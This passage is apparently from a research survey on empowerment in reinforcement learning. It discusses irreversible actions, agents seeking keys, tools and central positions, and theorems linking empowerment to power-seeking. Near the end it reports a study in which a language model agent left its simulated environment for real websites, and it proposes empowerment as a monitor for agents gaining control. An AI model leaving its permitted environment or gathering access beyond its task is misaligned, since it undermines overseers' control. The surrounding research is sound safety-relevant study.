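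E_sust(n, s) = log₂ of the number of states s′ such that the agent can get from s to s′ within n steps and from s′ back to s within n steps

Kim and Polani wanted a measure of sustainability that would apply to ecosystems as well as robots. Their example is a robot that can travel a distance d on one battery charge. At its charging station, the robot's empowerment includes every place up to d away. Sustainable empowerment leaves out places more than d/2 away, which the robot can visit only once because it cannot get back to recharge.

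If the state includes the battery's charge, the robot in this example would maximize its sustainable empowerment by turning around before it had gone too far to get back. Beyond that point, it could never regain the charge it uses, so it could not undo any further movement and its sustainable empowerment would be zero.

The result is different in the landscape that Kim and Polani used as their main test. A ridge rises from a low plain, with stepped ledges down both sides. The agent can climb down any step but can climb up only small ones, and the steps on the ridge are too high. Ordinary empowerment is highest on the open plain and on the ridge, where the agent can descend on either side. Sustainable empowerment on the ridge is more than 2 bits below its maximum, which means that it counts fewer than a quarter as many states there as it does where it is highest. The low value is accurate,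 because the agent can take back few of its moves on the ridge. But an agent that used sustainable empowerment as its goal would rank the plain above the ridge, and it could get there from the ridge only by the irreversible descent that Kim and Polani call unsustainable.

Maximizing sustainable empowerment therefore discourages one-way steps into places where the agent can undo little, and encourages them into places where it can undo a lot. Kim and Polani mapped the measure but did not run agents that maximize it. They observed that in an unchanging world such an agent could find the best place and stay there, and they left changing worlds to later work. *Quantifying sustainability in a system of coupled tipping element* (2020) applied both kinds of empowerment to a mathematical model of linked systems that can tip from one condition into another. The results suggest that both could serve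 as indicators for choosing a strategy to steer such a system.

The measure also protects the surroundings poorly if the agent's sensor is limited. Kim and Polani assumed a sensor that captures the complete state of the world. They note that an agent with an imperfect sensor only has to restore its earlier sensor reading. An agent that senses only its position could smash a vase, walk back to where it started and count the trip as reversible.

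### A wall, a maze and some boxes

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2014), in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, tried a different remedy. Their player chooses among plans of n steps by judging what it could do in the m steps after each plan ends. They call this soft-horizon empowerment. The player can keep only a few plans, so it groups those with overlapping futures into strategies and picks the most promising plan from each group.

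One of their tests is much like the ledge. The player starts on top of a wall between two rooms. It can drop into either room but cannot get back up, or it can stay on the wall by trying to move north or south, where it is blocked. Both n and m were 2. In 1,000 runs the player dropped every time, going east in 51.8 percent of runs and west in the rest. Anthony and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that maximizes the average number of moves available after the plan. Under that rule, the best plans on the wall and in the rooms scored equally, so the player chose among them at random and stayed on the wall in 34.2 percent of runs. The soft-horizon player's way of forecasting later options made it favor the rooms, even though it could not return to the wall.

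The researchers then made the controls in the east room unreliable. In half the runs they scrambled the directions, so that trying to go north, for example, took the player south. The soft-horizon player now dropped to the west every time and still never stayed on the wall. The player using the simpler rule behaved much as before.

Looking past the end of the plan made a large difference when the irreversible step was death. In a simplified game of Pac-Man, three ghosts chased the player through a maze by the shortest routes, and the player could no longer move after a ghost caught it. Anthony and colleagues ran 100 games from each of three starting positions for every combination of n and m. With m set to zero, the player made no attempt to avoid the ghosts, even with longer plans, because a position where it would be dead added as much to its count as one where it would be free. With m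 set to 1, it fled, and it survived longer as m increased.

When no other ghosts were near enough to surround it, the player also moved back and forth between two cells until a ghost was directly behind it, a habit few people would think of in this game. A ghost in the next cell moves predictably, which gave the player more control over what happened next. This control included a permanent option of dying on purpose, as Anthony and colleagues note, and empowerment counts that option like any other.

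In the puzzle Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Anthony and colleagues removed the target positions, which normally give the player a goal. In their first test, a box blocked a doorway, and the player could keep two of 256 possible four-step plans. When m, which sets how far the player looks ahead, was 3, about 95 percent of the chosen plans ended with the box pushed either into the doorway or to one side of it. When m was 5, about 93 percent ended with the player standing just below the untouched box. The player could reach 38 states from there, compared with 31 if it cleared the door immediately, because delaying the push left it able to move the box to either side.

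A harder test had three boxes in small side rooms, where a wrong push could trap them permanently. Of the 268 million possible 14-step plans, only 13 fully recovered a box. The player chose four plans in each of 100 runs, with m set to 5.

| | Fully recovered | Fully recovered or one step short |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 81% of runs | 93% |
| Box 2 | 43% | 53% |
| Box 3 | 69% | 82% |

Box 2 was the hardest to recover because the player could not get it through the doorway within 14 steps, so the best possible recovery still left it outside the main room. The player's plans recovered all three boxes in 35 percent of runs. Choosing at random would almost never have recovered even one, so the player was clearly protecting its ability to move the boxes.

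This protection depends on what the sensor covers and on the boxes being useful. The player's sensor covered the whole board, so each place where it could push a box counted as a different outcome, and a stuck box meant fewer outcomes. If the sensor had read only the player's position, a stuck box would have mattered only when it blocked the way. The player also had no reason to leave a box alone. It moved all three in every run, including the 47 percent of runs in which it did not get box 2 to within a step of recovery. Anthony and colleagues do not report how many boxes it trapped permanently.

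### Agents that learn which actions they can undo

To avoid irreversible steps as such, an agent needs a way to recognize them. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that this normally takes a working knowledge of physics, which most learning agents lack. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues developed a method that uses the order of events instead. If an agent always sees a vase intact first and broken later, breaking it is probably irreversible. If the agent sometimes sees one end of a room first and sometimes the other, it can probably go back and forth.

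For an action that leads from state s to state s′, the score is the proportion of cases in which s′ came after s, among all the cases in which both occurred:

score = (times s′ came after s) / (times s′ came after s + times s came after s′)

A score near 1 indicates a one-way step, and a score near 0.5 indicates one the agent can undo. In practice, a neural network learns to estimate the order from pairs of observations close together in time. In the ledge example, the agent is always on the ledge before it is on the floor, so the drop scores 1 however large the floor is.

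Grinsztajn and colleagues used the score to guide exploration and to control which actions the agent takes, and tested this in several environments, including Sokoban. In simple synthetic tasks, their agents learned to avoid failure entirely and to cause no side effects, even without access to the task's reward. Such an agent would avoid pushing a Sokoban box into a corner even if it had no use for the box. But reversibility alone gives it no reason to rescue a box, build a staircase or do anything else, so it needs another source of goals.

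*When to Ask for Help* (2022) builds on this by training a classifier to recognize when an agent has entered an irreversible state, so that the agent can ask for outside intervention. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) criticizes the 2021 method because its estimates depend on the agent's habits, its fixed time window misses long routes back, it applies one threshold to every situation, and it cannot undo a bad step after the agent has taken it. The first problem arises, for example, when an agent always walks east along a corridor. The agent always reaches western cells before eastern ones, so each step looks irreversible even though the agent could turn around at any time.

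Sorstkins and colleagues instead check whether the agent returns to its earlier state within K steps of an action. They keep a running average of the results, Φ, and subtract λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where λ sets the size of the penalty. This does not solve the first problem, because an agent that never turns around still never returns to an earlier state. They also add a rollback, so that when an action turns out much worse than expected, the program returns the agent to its state before the action.

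The researchers tested the method in two standard gridworlds. In CliffWalking, where the agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff, it cut falls by more than 99.8 percent and raised the average return by 55 percent. In Taxi, it cut illegal actions by at least 99.9 percent. When the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, they found that the rollback was mainly responsible for these improvements. The results therefore provide little evidence about the value of recognizing irreversible steps. A robot that has broken a vase cannot restore an earlier state the way a simulator can. A fall in standard CliffWalking is also not irreversible, since the agent loses points and returns to the start.

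Work on the problem continues, with *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposing a benchmark of reversibility for agents that learn without anyone resetting their environment.

A designer could combine a penalty of this kind with empowerment, but it would have to be large. Suppose the agent on the ledge maximizes the discounted sum of its empowerment, with γ at 0.9, and pays a single penalty for dropping. Compared with staying on the ledge, dropping gives it 0.42 more bits of empowerment after one step, 0.81 after two, 1.00 after three, and 1.06 at every step from the fourth on. The discounted sum of these gains is about 8.7 bits, so any smaller penalty leaves the drop worthwhile, even though the agent's empowerment on the ledge is only 3.58 bits. A larger γ requires a larger penalty. Banning actions that score as irreversible would keep the agent on the ledge at any γ, but it would also stop an agent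 from escaping a fire through a door that locks behind it.

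## Taking keys, tools and materials

Picking up a key raises an agent's empowerment before the agent unlocks anything. Empowerment measures what the agent could do within its horizon, and with the key it could open a door and enter the next room. Picking up a block that could bridge a gap, or wood that could become a tool, raises empowerment for the same reason. The increase depends on how much of the horizon the agent would otherwise spend fetching the object.

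Suppose six cells lie in a row, with a key in cell 1 and a locked door between cells 3 and 4. At each step the agent can move left or right, stay put or pick up the key. Once it has the key, it can walk through the door. Its sensor reads only its position.

With a horizon of three steps, an agent in cell 1 without the key can reach cells 1, 2 and 3, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It could pick up the key first, but it could then get no farther than cell 3 in the two remaining steps. Once it holds the key, it can also reach cell 4, and its empowerment rises to 2.00 bits. Each step toward the door adds another reachable cell. At the door, in cell 3, the agent can reach all six cells, and its empowerment is 2.58 bits. Going through the door would not increase its empowerment, because it can already reach every cell.

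With other horizons, the same row of cells leads to quite different behavior. The table gives the number of cells the agent can reach.

| Horizon | In cell 3, no key | In cell 2, no key | In cell 1, no key | In cell 1, with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 steps | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 steps | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 steps | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At a horizon of three steps, all the cells score the same while the agent lacks the key, so a greedy agent takes the key only if it happens to reach cell 1. At five, each step toward the key adds one reachable cell, so the agent walks straight to the key and picks it up. At six, it still walks to the key but gains nothing by picking it up. At eight, it doesn't need to be near the key. From cell 3, it can walk back in two steps, pick up the key in one and get to cell 6 in five more, so it can reach all six cells whether or not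 it already has the key.

An agent that looks further ahead can therefore have less reason to take things, provided they will still be there later. This is only true if the horizon is a fixed number of steps. If empowerment is calculated from the state after a random number of steps, as in the 2026 work on skills, any delay lowers empowerment. An agent in cell 3 needs three steps to get the key, and during those steps nobody could tell which cell beyond the door it was heading for. With γ at 0.9, there is a 27 percent chance that the state used is from one of those three steps.

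### Keys and boxes in gridworlds

In 2015 Mohamed and Rezende tested their image-based estimator in two rooms connected by a door that the agent could open only with a key. Before the agent had the key, empowerment was highest in the area around the key. Afterward, it was highest close to the door. The row of six cells shows the same pattern at a horizon of four, with empowerment highest in cell 1 before the agent has the key and in the cells around the door afterward.

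They also mapped empowerment in four versions of a single room. In an empty room it was nearly uniform except close to the walls. A fixed box lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the agent. A box that the agent could push raised it, and with a row of four such boxes empowerment was highest around the row. The agent saw the whole room, so the position of a box counted toward empowerment, as it did in Sokoban.

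These results map where empowerment is high. They show that an agent seeking high empowerment is drawn to keys and movable boxes, but they don't include how often an agent went to those places or what it did with the boxes.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues had an agent act on such values in a five-by-five grid with walls. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and a key lies at the top. Without the key, the agent cannot enter certain parts of the grid. It can move, stay put, pick up the key, and put the key down again where it found it.

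Ji and colleagues estimated the empowerment of each state, with and without the key, and trained a policy to maximize the discounted sum of those values (γ = 0.99). The agent went to the key, picked it up and then walked to the center of the grid. The center lies halfway between the starting cell and the key, so an agent that valued only a central position could have stopped there on the way. This agent continued to the key because the center has higher empowerment when the agent holds the key. The result fits the paper's theorem relating empowerment to central states. It comes from one trained policy in one small grid, but the grid was simple enough that luck probably played little part.

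### A bridge over lava

Unlike a key, which stays useful after the agent has used it, a building block leaves the agent's hands once it is placed. In 2014, Salge and colleagues tested whether an agent would still pick up a block and use it. Their world measured 5 by 6 by 5 blocks, and a stream of lava divided it into a smaller and a larger part. The agent started in the smaller part and could not walk across the lava, which was deadly even from above.

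The controller was the same as in the spreading-lava runs and used 1,000 random sequences of 15 steps for each action. The score had no term for reaching the other side of the stream.

The agent usually picked up a block of earth one cell back from the lava. If it had taken one from the edge, it would have fallen into the hole and died. It then carried the block to the stream, placed it on top of the lava near the middle, and crossed to the larger side. It never touched the lava, and it usually did not remove the blocks that contained the stream. Nearly all the agents built a bridge at the start. Their later actions varied much more, and Salge and colleagues suggest that this is because later projects, such as stairs and holes, added less empowerment than the bridge had.

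The agent planned only one step ahead but completed a project that took several steps. According to Salge and colleagues, it could do this because each part of the project increased its options. Picking up the block gave it some new options, and putting the block down over the lava gave it more.

Random sampling probably helped. In the row of six cells, an agent with a long enough horizon gained nothing by picking up the key, and 15 steps should be plenty for fetching a block and crossing a stream. But the agent in the block world counted only the reachable positions that its random sequences found. Suppose crossing takes three particular actions in a row. With twelve actions to choose from, a random sequence starts with those three about once in 1,728 tries, so a batch of 1,000 will probably contain none or one. After the agent has completed the first action, a random sequence starts with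 the other two once in 144 tries, so the batch will contain about seven. The count then includes more positions on the far side, even though the agent could already reach them before it took the first action.

### One policy to gather options and another to spend them

The agent with the key stops at the door because maximizing potential empowerment gives it a reason to obtain things but often no reason to use them. SEE, the method in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, uses two policies, which Ji and colleagues describe as one that accrues empowerment and one that spends it.

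The spending policy carries out the skills. It receives a random code z at the start of each one, and its reward depends on how well the classifier can recognize that code afterward:

log [ q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z) ]

where s₀ is the state in which the skill began, s₊ is a later state, q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct code, and p is the probability of drawing that code by chance. If there were eight equally likely codes and the classifier gave the correct one a probability of one half, the reward would be log₂ (0.5 / 0.125), or 2 bits. If the outcome revealed nothing, it would be zero. The policy therefore earns most when every skill leaves a recognizable mark on the world.

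SEE scores a state for the gathering policy by drawing eight skill codes at random and averaging the spending policy's expected reward when it starts each skill in that state.

In every training episode, the gathering policy acts for 100 steps. The program then draws a code for a skill, and the spending policy carries out that skill for the rest of the episode. The agent therefore practices its skills in the places the gathering policy has reached. If the skills were trained separately, from the usual starting point far from any useful object, the training would give poor estimates of what the agent could do elsewhere.

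### Cubes in a corner

BuilderBench is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot gripper handles cubes. Ji and colleagues put three cubes in the corner of a walled area and started the gripper at the edge, far from them. Only the positions of the cubes counted toward empowerment, so the gripper had almost no empowerment when it could not reach them.

The gathering policy moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there. From that position it could push them out into the open, rather than only farther into the corner as it would have from the front. The skills then knocked the cubes in different directions. The gripper's position resembles that of the Sokoban player, which stood beside an untouched box where it could still push the box either way.

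Ji and colleagues compared SEE with Mohamed and Rezende's method and the method from *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*. Both older methods disturbed the cubes but did not keep the gripper near them. With SEE, the gripper approached the cubes on average over five training runs, each with a different random seed and 128 test episodes. However, the cubes and the gripper always started in the same places, so the agent only had to learn one route to one set of cubes, which is easier than finding useful objects wherever they are.

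In another test, a simulated ant shared an arena with a ball, and only the ball's position counted. The ant walked to the ball and used its skills to kick and dribble it in different directions. The ball started in the center of the arena, so the walk alone would not show whether the ant was seeking the ball or the center. The older methods did not consistently bring the ant close to the ball.

### Materials, tools and shelters in Crafter

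Crafter is a survival game in the style of Minecraft, with a new random map for every game. The player has to eat, drink, sleep, and deal with zombies and skeletons. The player can cut wood, use it to build a crafting table, make tools at the table, and mine stone with them. The game records 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. Ji and colleagues used a faster version, Craftax-Classic, and gave their agents no reward for achievements.

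They counted only differences in the agent's inventory toward empowerment, so materials can increase it directly. Suppose an agent stands beside a crafting table where it can turn a piece of wood into a pickaxe or a sword, but can make only one of each. It has a horizon of two steps and can't find more wood. With no wood, it has only one possible inventory, so its empowerment is zero bits. With one piece, it can keep the wood, make the pickaxe or make the sword, which gives it 1.58 bits. A second piece also lets it make both tools, and this fourth outcome raises its empowerment to 2.00 bits. A third piece doesn't increase empowerment further because the agent can't make anything else.

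If the agent turns one of its two pieces of wood into a pickaxe, its only remaining choice is whether to make the sword, so its empowerment falls to 1 bit. An agent that maximizes potential empowerment would therefore keep the wood, unless the pickaxe gives it access to enough new materials, such as stone. Maximizing this measure readily leads an agent to gather materials, but whether it makes tools depends on what the tools let it do next.

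After a billion steps of training, SEE's agents consistently unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per game. The best earlier methods based on intrinsic rewards reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. SEE's result is an average over five seeds, each tested in 128 random worlds. SEE's estimate of empowerment rose during training along with the number of achievements.

The comparison is uneven because SEE used nearly twice as much simulated experience as the official step count suggests. For every counted step, the simulator ran about 0.9 extra steps from copied game states to train the classifier. The score also combines the two policies, with 100 steps of gathering followed by up to 900 steps of a skill, so it does not show how much the agent would collect if it only maximized potential empowerment. A higher score does not always mean more empowerment either, since a variant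 whose reward no longer estimated empowerment unlocked more than nine achievements.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the score with individual episodes. In one, the gathering policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led to different achievements, including sleeping and waking up, making a pickaxe, planting a sapling, collecting stone, building a furnace and defeating an enemy. The gathering policy had already used some of its wood, so the division between gathering and using materials was not strict.

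Early in training, agents also built shelters from plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues call houses. They report that the agents did this at night, when enemies appear, and interpret it as a defense. But they also list building houses among the skills, and the skill policy earns its reward by leaving recognizable differences in the inventory. Putting down a table creates such a difference by using up wood, so a skill could leave a ring of tables behind even if the shelter had no benefit. Checking whether agents build less when there are no enemies could help distinguish these explanations, but Ji and colleagues do not report such a test.

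The findings from SEE rest on quite different amounts of evidence:

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The gripper moves to the cubes and stays there | Average over 5 seeds, 128 episodes each |
| The skills push the cubes in different directions | Traces of 4 skills from 1 seed |
| Agents unlock 7 to 8 achievements in Crafter | Average over 5 seeds, 128 worlds each |
| An agent collects wood, builds a table and makes a sword | 1 episode |
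| An agent builds a house | 1 illustrated run, with other structures in selected episodes from the other 4 seeds |
| An agent dodges and kills enemies | 1 illustrated run |

The averages make it fairly certain that SEE's agents gather materials and make things. The illustrated runs show that the agents sometimes build houses and fight, but not how often.

### People playing Crafter

People also collect materials in Crafter when nobody tells them to. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 adults and 26 children with several kinds of trained agents. The people watched a short video about the controls, then played for up to 20 minutes without a score or a goal. The game was a slightly easier version of Crafter, with longer days and without five of the most advanced actions.

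Lidayan and colleagues trained three kinds of agents, 13 of each, for a million steps, and used agents that acted at random as a baseline. They rewarded one kind for reaching unfamiliar situations, another for visiting varied states, and the third for unlocking achievements and staying healthy. None of the agents maximized empowerment.

The researchers calculated empowerment afterward from the recorded games. They described each situation by what the player was facing, what it was carrying and whether its health or other levels had just gone up. For every situation a player had been in, they calculated how much influence a single action had on the next situation, and added up the results. They left out plain movement. Among both adults and children, players with higher empowerment totals tended to unlock more achievements, as did players with higher entropy, a measure of how varied their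 situations were. Entropy rose quickly at first and then leveled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily.

The correlation is weak evidence that people seek empowerment. The total is a sum over situations, and each situation is defined partly by the player's inventory. A player who collects many kinds of material and makes many tools therefore passes through more situations, each of which can add to the total. These activities also unlock achievements, so the two numbers would tend to rise together whatever the player's motive.

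Agents trained with rewards for achievements and agents trained with rewards for unfamiliar situations ended up with similar empowerment totals, and both did better than the children. An agent can gain a lot of measured empowerment while pursuing something else. In a game where most progress requires materials and tools, many different goals lead to collecting them.

### Passwords as keys

A password works much like the key in the gridworlds, because typing it correctly gives access to pages that were closed before. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tested whether gaining this kind of access raises the measured empowerment of language model agents.

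EELMA measures effective empowerment, the influence that an agent's actual choices have on what happens later. It turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. It then trains networks to score how well a later page fits the current page and the agent's action, and how well it fits the current page alone. The difference between the scores indicates how much the action mattered. If the agent would have reached the same page whatever it typed, the difference is close to zero.

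They first checked the method in small text-based gridworlds where they could calculate the right answer. An agent shut in by fixed boxes could only move between two cells, and its empowerment was very low. Its empowerment was higher when there was a way out between the boxes, and higher still when it was shut in by boxes it could move. Movable boxes had also raised empowerment in Mohamed and Rezende's maps.

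The benefit depended on whether the agent could use the boxes. In a four-by-four grid with six movable boxes, agents had 0.19 bits of effective empowerment when told to reason before acting, compared with 0.01 bits without that instruction. As Song and colleagues increased the number of boxes from four to seven, the agents achieved a smaller share of the maximum possible empowerment.

The password test used a simulated website for managing an online shop, changed so that it no longer logged the agent in automatically. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in before it could do its assigned task. Logging in earned no reward of its own. GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. It failed without that memory, and so did the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

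Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. Mutual information cannot be negative, and Song and colleagues attribute the negative values to their approximation. The difference was clear for passwords, which averaged 0.154 bits when valid and −0.112 bits when invalid. It was not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a correct username gives no access without the correct password.

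Gaining access raised measured empowerment in this test. But the agents had been given tasks that required them to log in, so the test could not show whether they would seek access for its own sake. Song and colleagues suggest using the measure to monitor agents, since it could flag an agent that gains control of a system, even if nobody had listed the forbidden steps beforehand.

Two of their other results show what such a monitor would pick up. On tasks involving a simulated copy of Reddit, the model Qwen did poorly but had fairly high empowerment. In 40 percent of its attempts, it had left the simulation and gone to outside websites, including the real Reddit. The high value was misleading as a sign of skill at the task, but the agent had in fact reached places outside its intended environment. In a customer-service test where all the models failed nearly every task, smaller models had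 higher empowerment than larger ones. The smaller models had invented many different invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message. The measure counted these distinguishable results as influence, although the agents had gained access to nothing.

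## Moving to central places and doorways

An agent can also gain options just by moving. In an empty room, it has the most options in the middle, away from the walls. Depending on the horizon, a doorway to another room can give it even more options, because both rooms are close by.

Suppose a one-cell doorway in the middle of a shared wall joins two rooms of five by five cells. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reads its position. The table gives the number of cells the agent can reach.

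| Horizon | From the center of a room | From the doorway | From a far corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 steps | 22 | 19 | 10 |
| 5 steps | 30 | 39 | 19 |
| 14 steps | 51 | 51 | 51 |

With a horizon of two or three steps, the agent can reach fewer cells from the doorway than from the center of a room, because the walls beside the doorway block more cells than the second room adds. At five steps, empowerment is higher in the doorway (5.29 bits) than in the center of a room (4.91 bits). At 14, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so empowerment is the same everywhere and the agent has no reason to prefer one place. Researchers call a state like this doorway a *bottleneck*, because an agent must pass through it to get from one region to another.

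### Maps of mazes and rooms

In their first paper, in 2005, Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment in a maze of ten by ten cells. Depending on where it started, the agent could reach two to five cells in one step and about 23 to 85 in ten steps.

The researchers compared the map of ten-step empowerment with the average length of the shortest path from each cell to all the others. Cells with high empowerment tended to have short average paths, so an agent seeking empowerment would move to the well-connected parts of the maze. The match was rough, and the researchers expected that it would no longer hold if a predator entered the maze, because the average distances would stay the same but empowerment would fall wherever the predator could catch the agent.

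Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *On Preferred States of Agents*, tested the same idea in much larger worlds in 2008. They compared empowerment with closeness centrality, a standard measure of how near a point in a network is to all the others:

C(v) = (g − 1) / (sum of the shortest distances from v to every other point)

where g is the number of points. Each point in their network was a complete state of the world, including the positions of any objects. One world was an open grid with a single box that the agent could push. Starting on top of the box and trying every sequence of 30 actions produced 419,121 states.

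Both measures rose as the agent approached the box, because it could then reach states with the box in different positions. A central state in this sense can therefore be beside a useful object, even if it is not in the middle of an area. When the box was too far to reach within the horizon of three, five or seven steps, empowerment was the same everywhere, so an agent relying on it would have had no reason to walk toward the box.

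The other world was a random network of 400,000 points, a few of which had far more connections than the rest. Among the most central points, even two-step empowerment correlated strongly with centrality, and the correlation was stronger for three-step empowerment. Longer horizons weakened the correlation because the agent could reach nearly the whole network from most points, as in the last row of the table above. Anthony and colleagues suggest that an agent in an unknown world should start with the shortest horizon and lengthen it only if it finds no differences between places.

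An agent needs a map of the whole world to compute closeness centrality, but it can compute empowerment from only the part it can reach within its horizon. The correlation suggests that an agent can often find well-connected places without a full map, if its horizon is a suitable length for that world.

Mohamed and Rezende found similar patterns in 2015 with their image-based estimator. Empowerment was highest at the centers of a large room and a cross-shaped room, and near both doors in a two-room environment. In the two-room environment, the estimates correlated almost perfectly with the exact values but had an R² of 0.90, so they may have been consistently too low or too high. They would still rank the cells correctly, and a greedy agent only needs the ranking.

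These studies mapped where empowerment was high but did not record agents moving to those places. In 2026, Ji and colleagues trained a policy on the empowerment values of an empty 5×5 grid room, with γ at 0.95. The agent walked to the center, and from there its skills covered every cell in the room.

### Empowerment as a radius

Ji and colleagues also proved a theorem that relates empowerment to a kind of centrality, including in worlds with noise. It describes each behavior by its *occupancy*, the share of discounted future time that the agent spends in each state:

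p(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

If γ is 0.9 and the agent moves into a room on its first step and stays there, its occupancy is 10 percent for the starting state and 90 percent for the room. The occupancies of all behaviors available from a state s₀ form a set, 𝒫(s₀), which represents the futures the agent can reach.

The theorem measures distances in this set with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s) / q(s)]. The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and large when p gives a lot of weight to states that q makes unlikely. Potential empowerment is then

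E(s₀) = min over q of max over p in 𝒫(s₀) of D(p‖q)

Empowerment is the distance from a distribution q to the farthest reachable occupancy, where q is chosen to make that distance as small as possible. This is like finding the radius of the smallest circle that encloses a set of points, with q as the center. The best skills all lie on the edge of the circle, equally far from q.

Suppose the agent can step into any of four rooms and stay there, with γ at 0.9. The center q gives 10 percent to the starting state and 22.5 percent to each room. Each of the four skills goes to a different room, giving 10 percent to the starting state and 90 percent to that room. Each skill's distance from the center is 0.9 × log₂ (0.9 / 0.225), or 1.8 bits. If the doors often led to the wrong room, the four occupancies would be more alike and the radius would be smaller.

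An agent that maximizes empowerment seeks the state whose circle of possible futures has the largest radius. The center of that circle is an average of those futures, not a physical location. In an open room, the state with the largest radius is the middle of the floor. In the gridworld with a key, it was the middle of the floor with the agent holding the key.

### Time saved by committing to a skill

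Ji and colleagues give a second formula that is easier to relate to doorways. An agent tries repeatedly to end up in some state s₊, starting from s₀ each time. Let H(s₀ → s₊) be the average number of tries it needs if it picks a random skill every time, and H(s₀ → s₊ | Z) the average number if it always uses skill Z. In a world with separate, countable states,

E(s₀) = max over π of the average of [log₂ H(s₀ → s₊) − log₂ H(s₀ → s₊ | Z)]

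where the average covers the skills and the states they lead to. If eight skills reliably lead to eight different places, the agent needs eight tries on average to reach a given place at random, but only one with the right skill. The saving is log₂ 8 − log₂ 1, or 3 bits. If every skill leads to the same place, choosing one saves nothing.

In a doorway, choosing a skill that goes left over one that goes right makes a large difference to where the agent soon ends up. Ji and colleagues use this to explain why bottlenecks have high empowerment. But the formula holds for every state, including corners, so it does not prove that doorways have higher empowerment than other places, and Ji and colleagues rely on experiments to support that claim.

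One experiment used two grids of eight by eight cells, each divided in half by a wall. One wall had an opening in the center and the other had an opening in a corner. With γ at 0.5, which corresponds to looking about two steps ahead, empowerment was high at the central opening in the first grid and in the centers of the two halves in the second. With γ at 0.95, or about 20 steps, empowerment peaked at the opening in both grids.

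The table for the two rooms shows the same shift from the center of a room to the doorway as the horizon grows. An opening in a corner is a poor position over a short horizon because walls block most nearby moves. An agent has to look further ahead before access to the other half makes up for that.

Ji and colleagues repeated the test with a version of empowerment in which the agent draws a new skill whenever one ends and continues from wherever it is. The openings again scored high. This version equals the expected reduction in *temporal distance*, a measure of travel time that also works in continuous worlds, where an agent almost never reaches a given state exactly.

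### Whether these places help with later goals

A doorway looks like a sensible place to wait for instructions. Salge and colleagues had proposed in 2013 that empowerment would produce behavior that helps with a wide range of goals. Ji and colleagues tested this idea mathematically. In their setup, an agent learns a set of skills without any task. It then receives a randomly drawn reward function and uses whichever skill earns the most under it. The usefulness of the starting state is the average result:

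J(s₀) = average over r of max over z of E[r(S₊) | z, s₀]

where r is the reward function and z is a skill. The reward of each state comes from a bell curve centered on zero, independently of the others. If there are n states and the agent has no reason to treat any of them differently, the variance of each reward is n. This scaling ensures that splitting one state into two does not change the answer. Under these conditions,

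J(s₀) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

The formula measures I in natural units (nats), and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Each bit of empowerment therefore guarantees an average reward of at least about 0.34.

The guarantee is often far below what the agent actually gets. If its skills reliably lead to four places, and those are the only places counted, it has 2 bits of empowerment and a guaranteed average of 0.69, but it would average 2.06 by picking the best of the four. With 100 places, the guarantee is about 2.3 and the actual average about 25. In Ji and colleagues' own tests, the guarantee also became looser as the number of outcomes grew, and it became tighter as the agent's control became more reliable.

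Because the theorem gives only a minimum, a state with more empowerment can be less useful. Ji and colleagues compare a place with two certain outcomes to one with three uncertain outcomes, where each skill reaches its intended outcome with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60.

| | Two certain outcomes | Three uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the intended outcome | 100% | 77% |
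| Empowerment | 1.00 bit | 0.57 bits |
| Average reward with the best skill | 0.80 | 0.95 |

An empowerment-maximizing agent would choose the two certain outcomes over the three uncertain ones, although the three would earn it more reward on average. A third outcome gives the agent another chance of finding a high reward, which more than makes up for its mistakes. Empowerment penalizes those mistakes more heavily than average reward does.

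This example depends on how the researchers scaled the rewards. Their rule gives each reward a variance of 3 when there are three outcomes and 2 when there are two. If every reward had a variance of 1, the two certain outcomes would be slightly better, with an average reward of 0.56 against 0.55. The disagreement returns if the three skills become a little more reliable. At 80 percent, they would earn 0.59 on average, but their empowerment would still be only 0.66 bits.

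The gap can be much larger in continuous worlds. Suppose 1,024 skills lead to 1,024 distinguishable points, all within one millimeter of each other. With γ at 0.9, the agent has at least 9 bits of empowerment. But if reward changes by at most one unit per meter, switching skills changes the average reward by no more than 0.0018. Adding more points in the same area raises empowerment without limit but gives the agent almost nothing useful. Adding noise, as Jung and colleagues did in their balancing tasks, guards against this.

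Empowerment can also be useless in a world with separate states if the later goals are not spread evenly over them. An agent that can reach any of 64 rooms has six bits of empowerment, but if every room always gives the same reward, its choice of room does not affect its reward. Ji and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any amount of empowerment. They conclude that Salge and colleagues' proposal has partial support in worlds with separate states but does not hold in general.

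### POWER and agents with other goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measured an agent's options by the rewards it could obtain. Their measure, POWER, is the average value of a state over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

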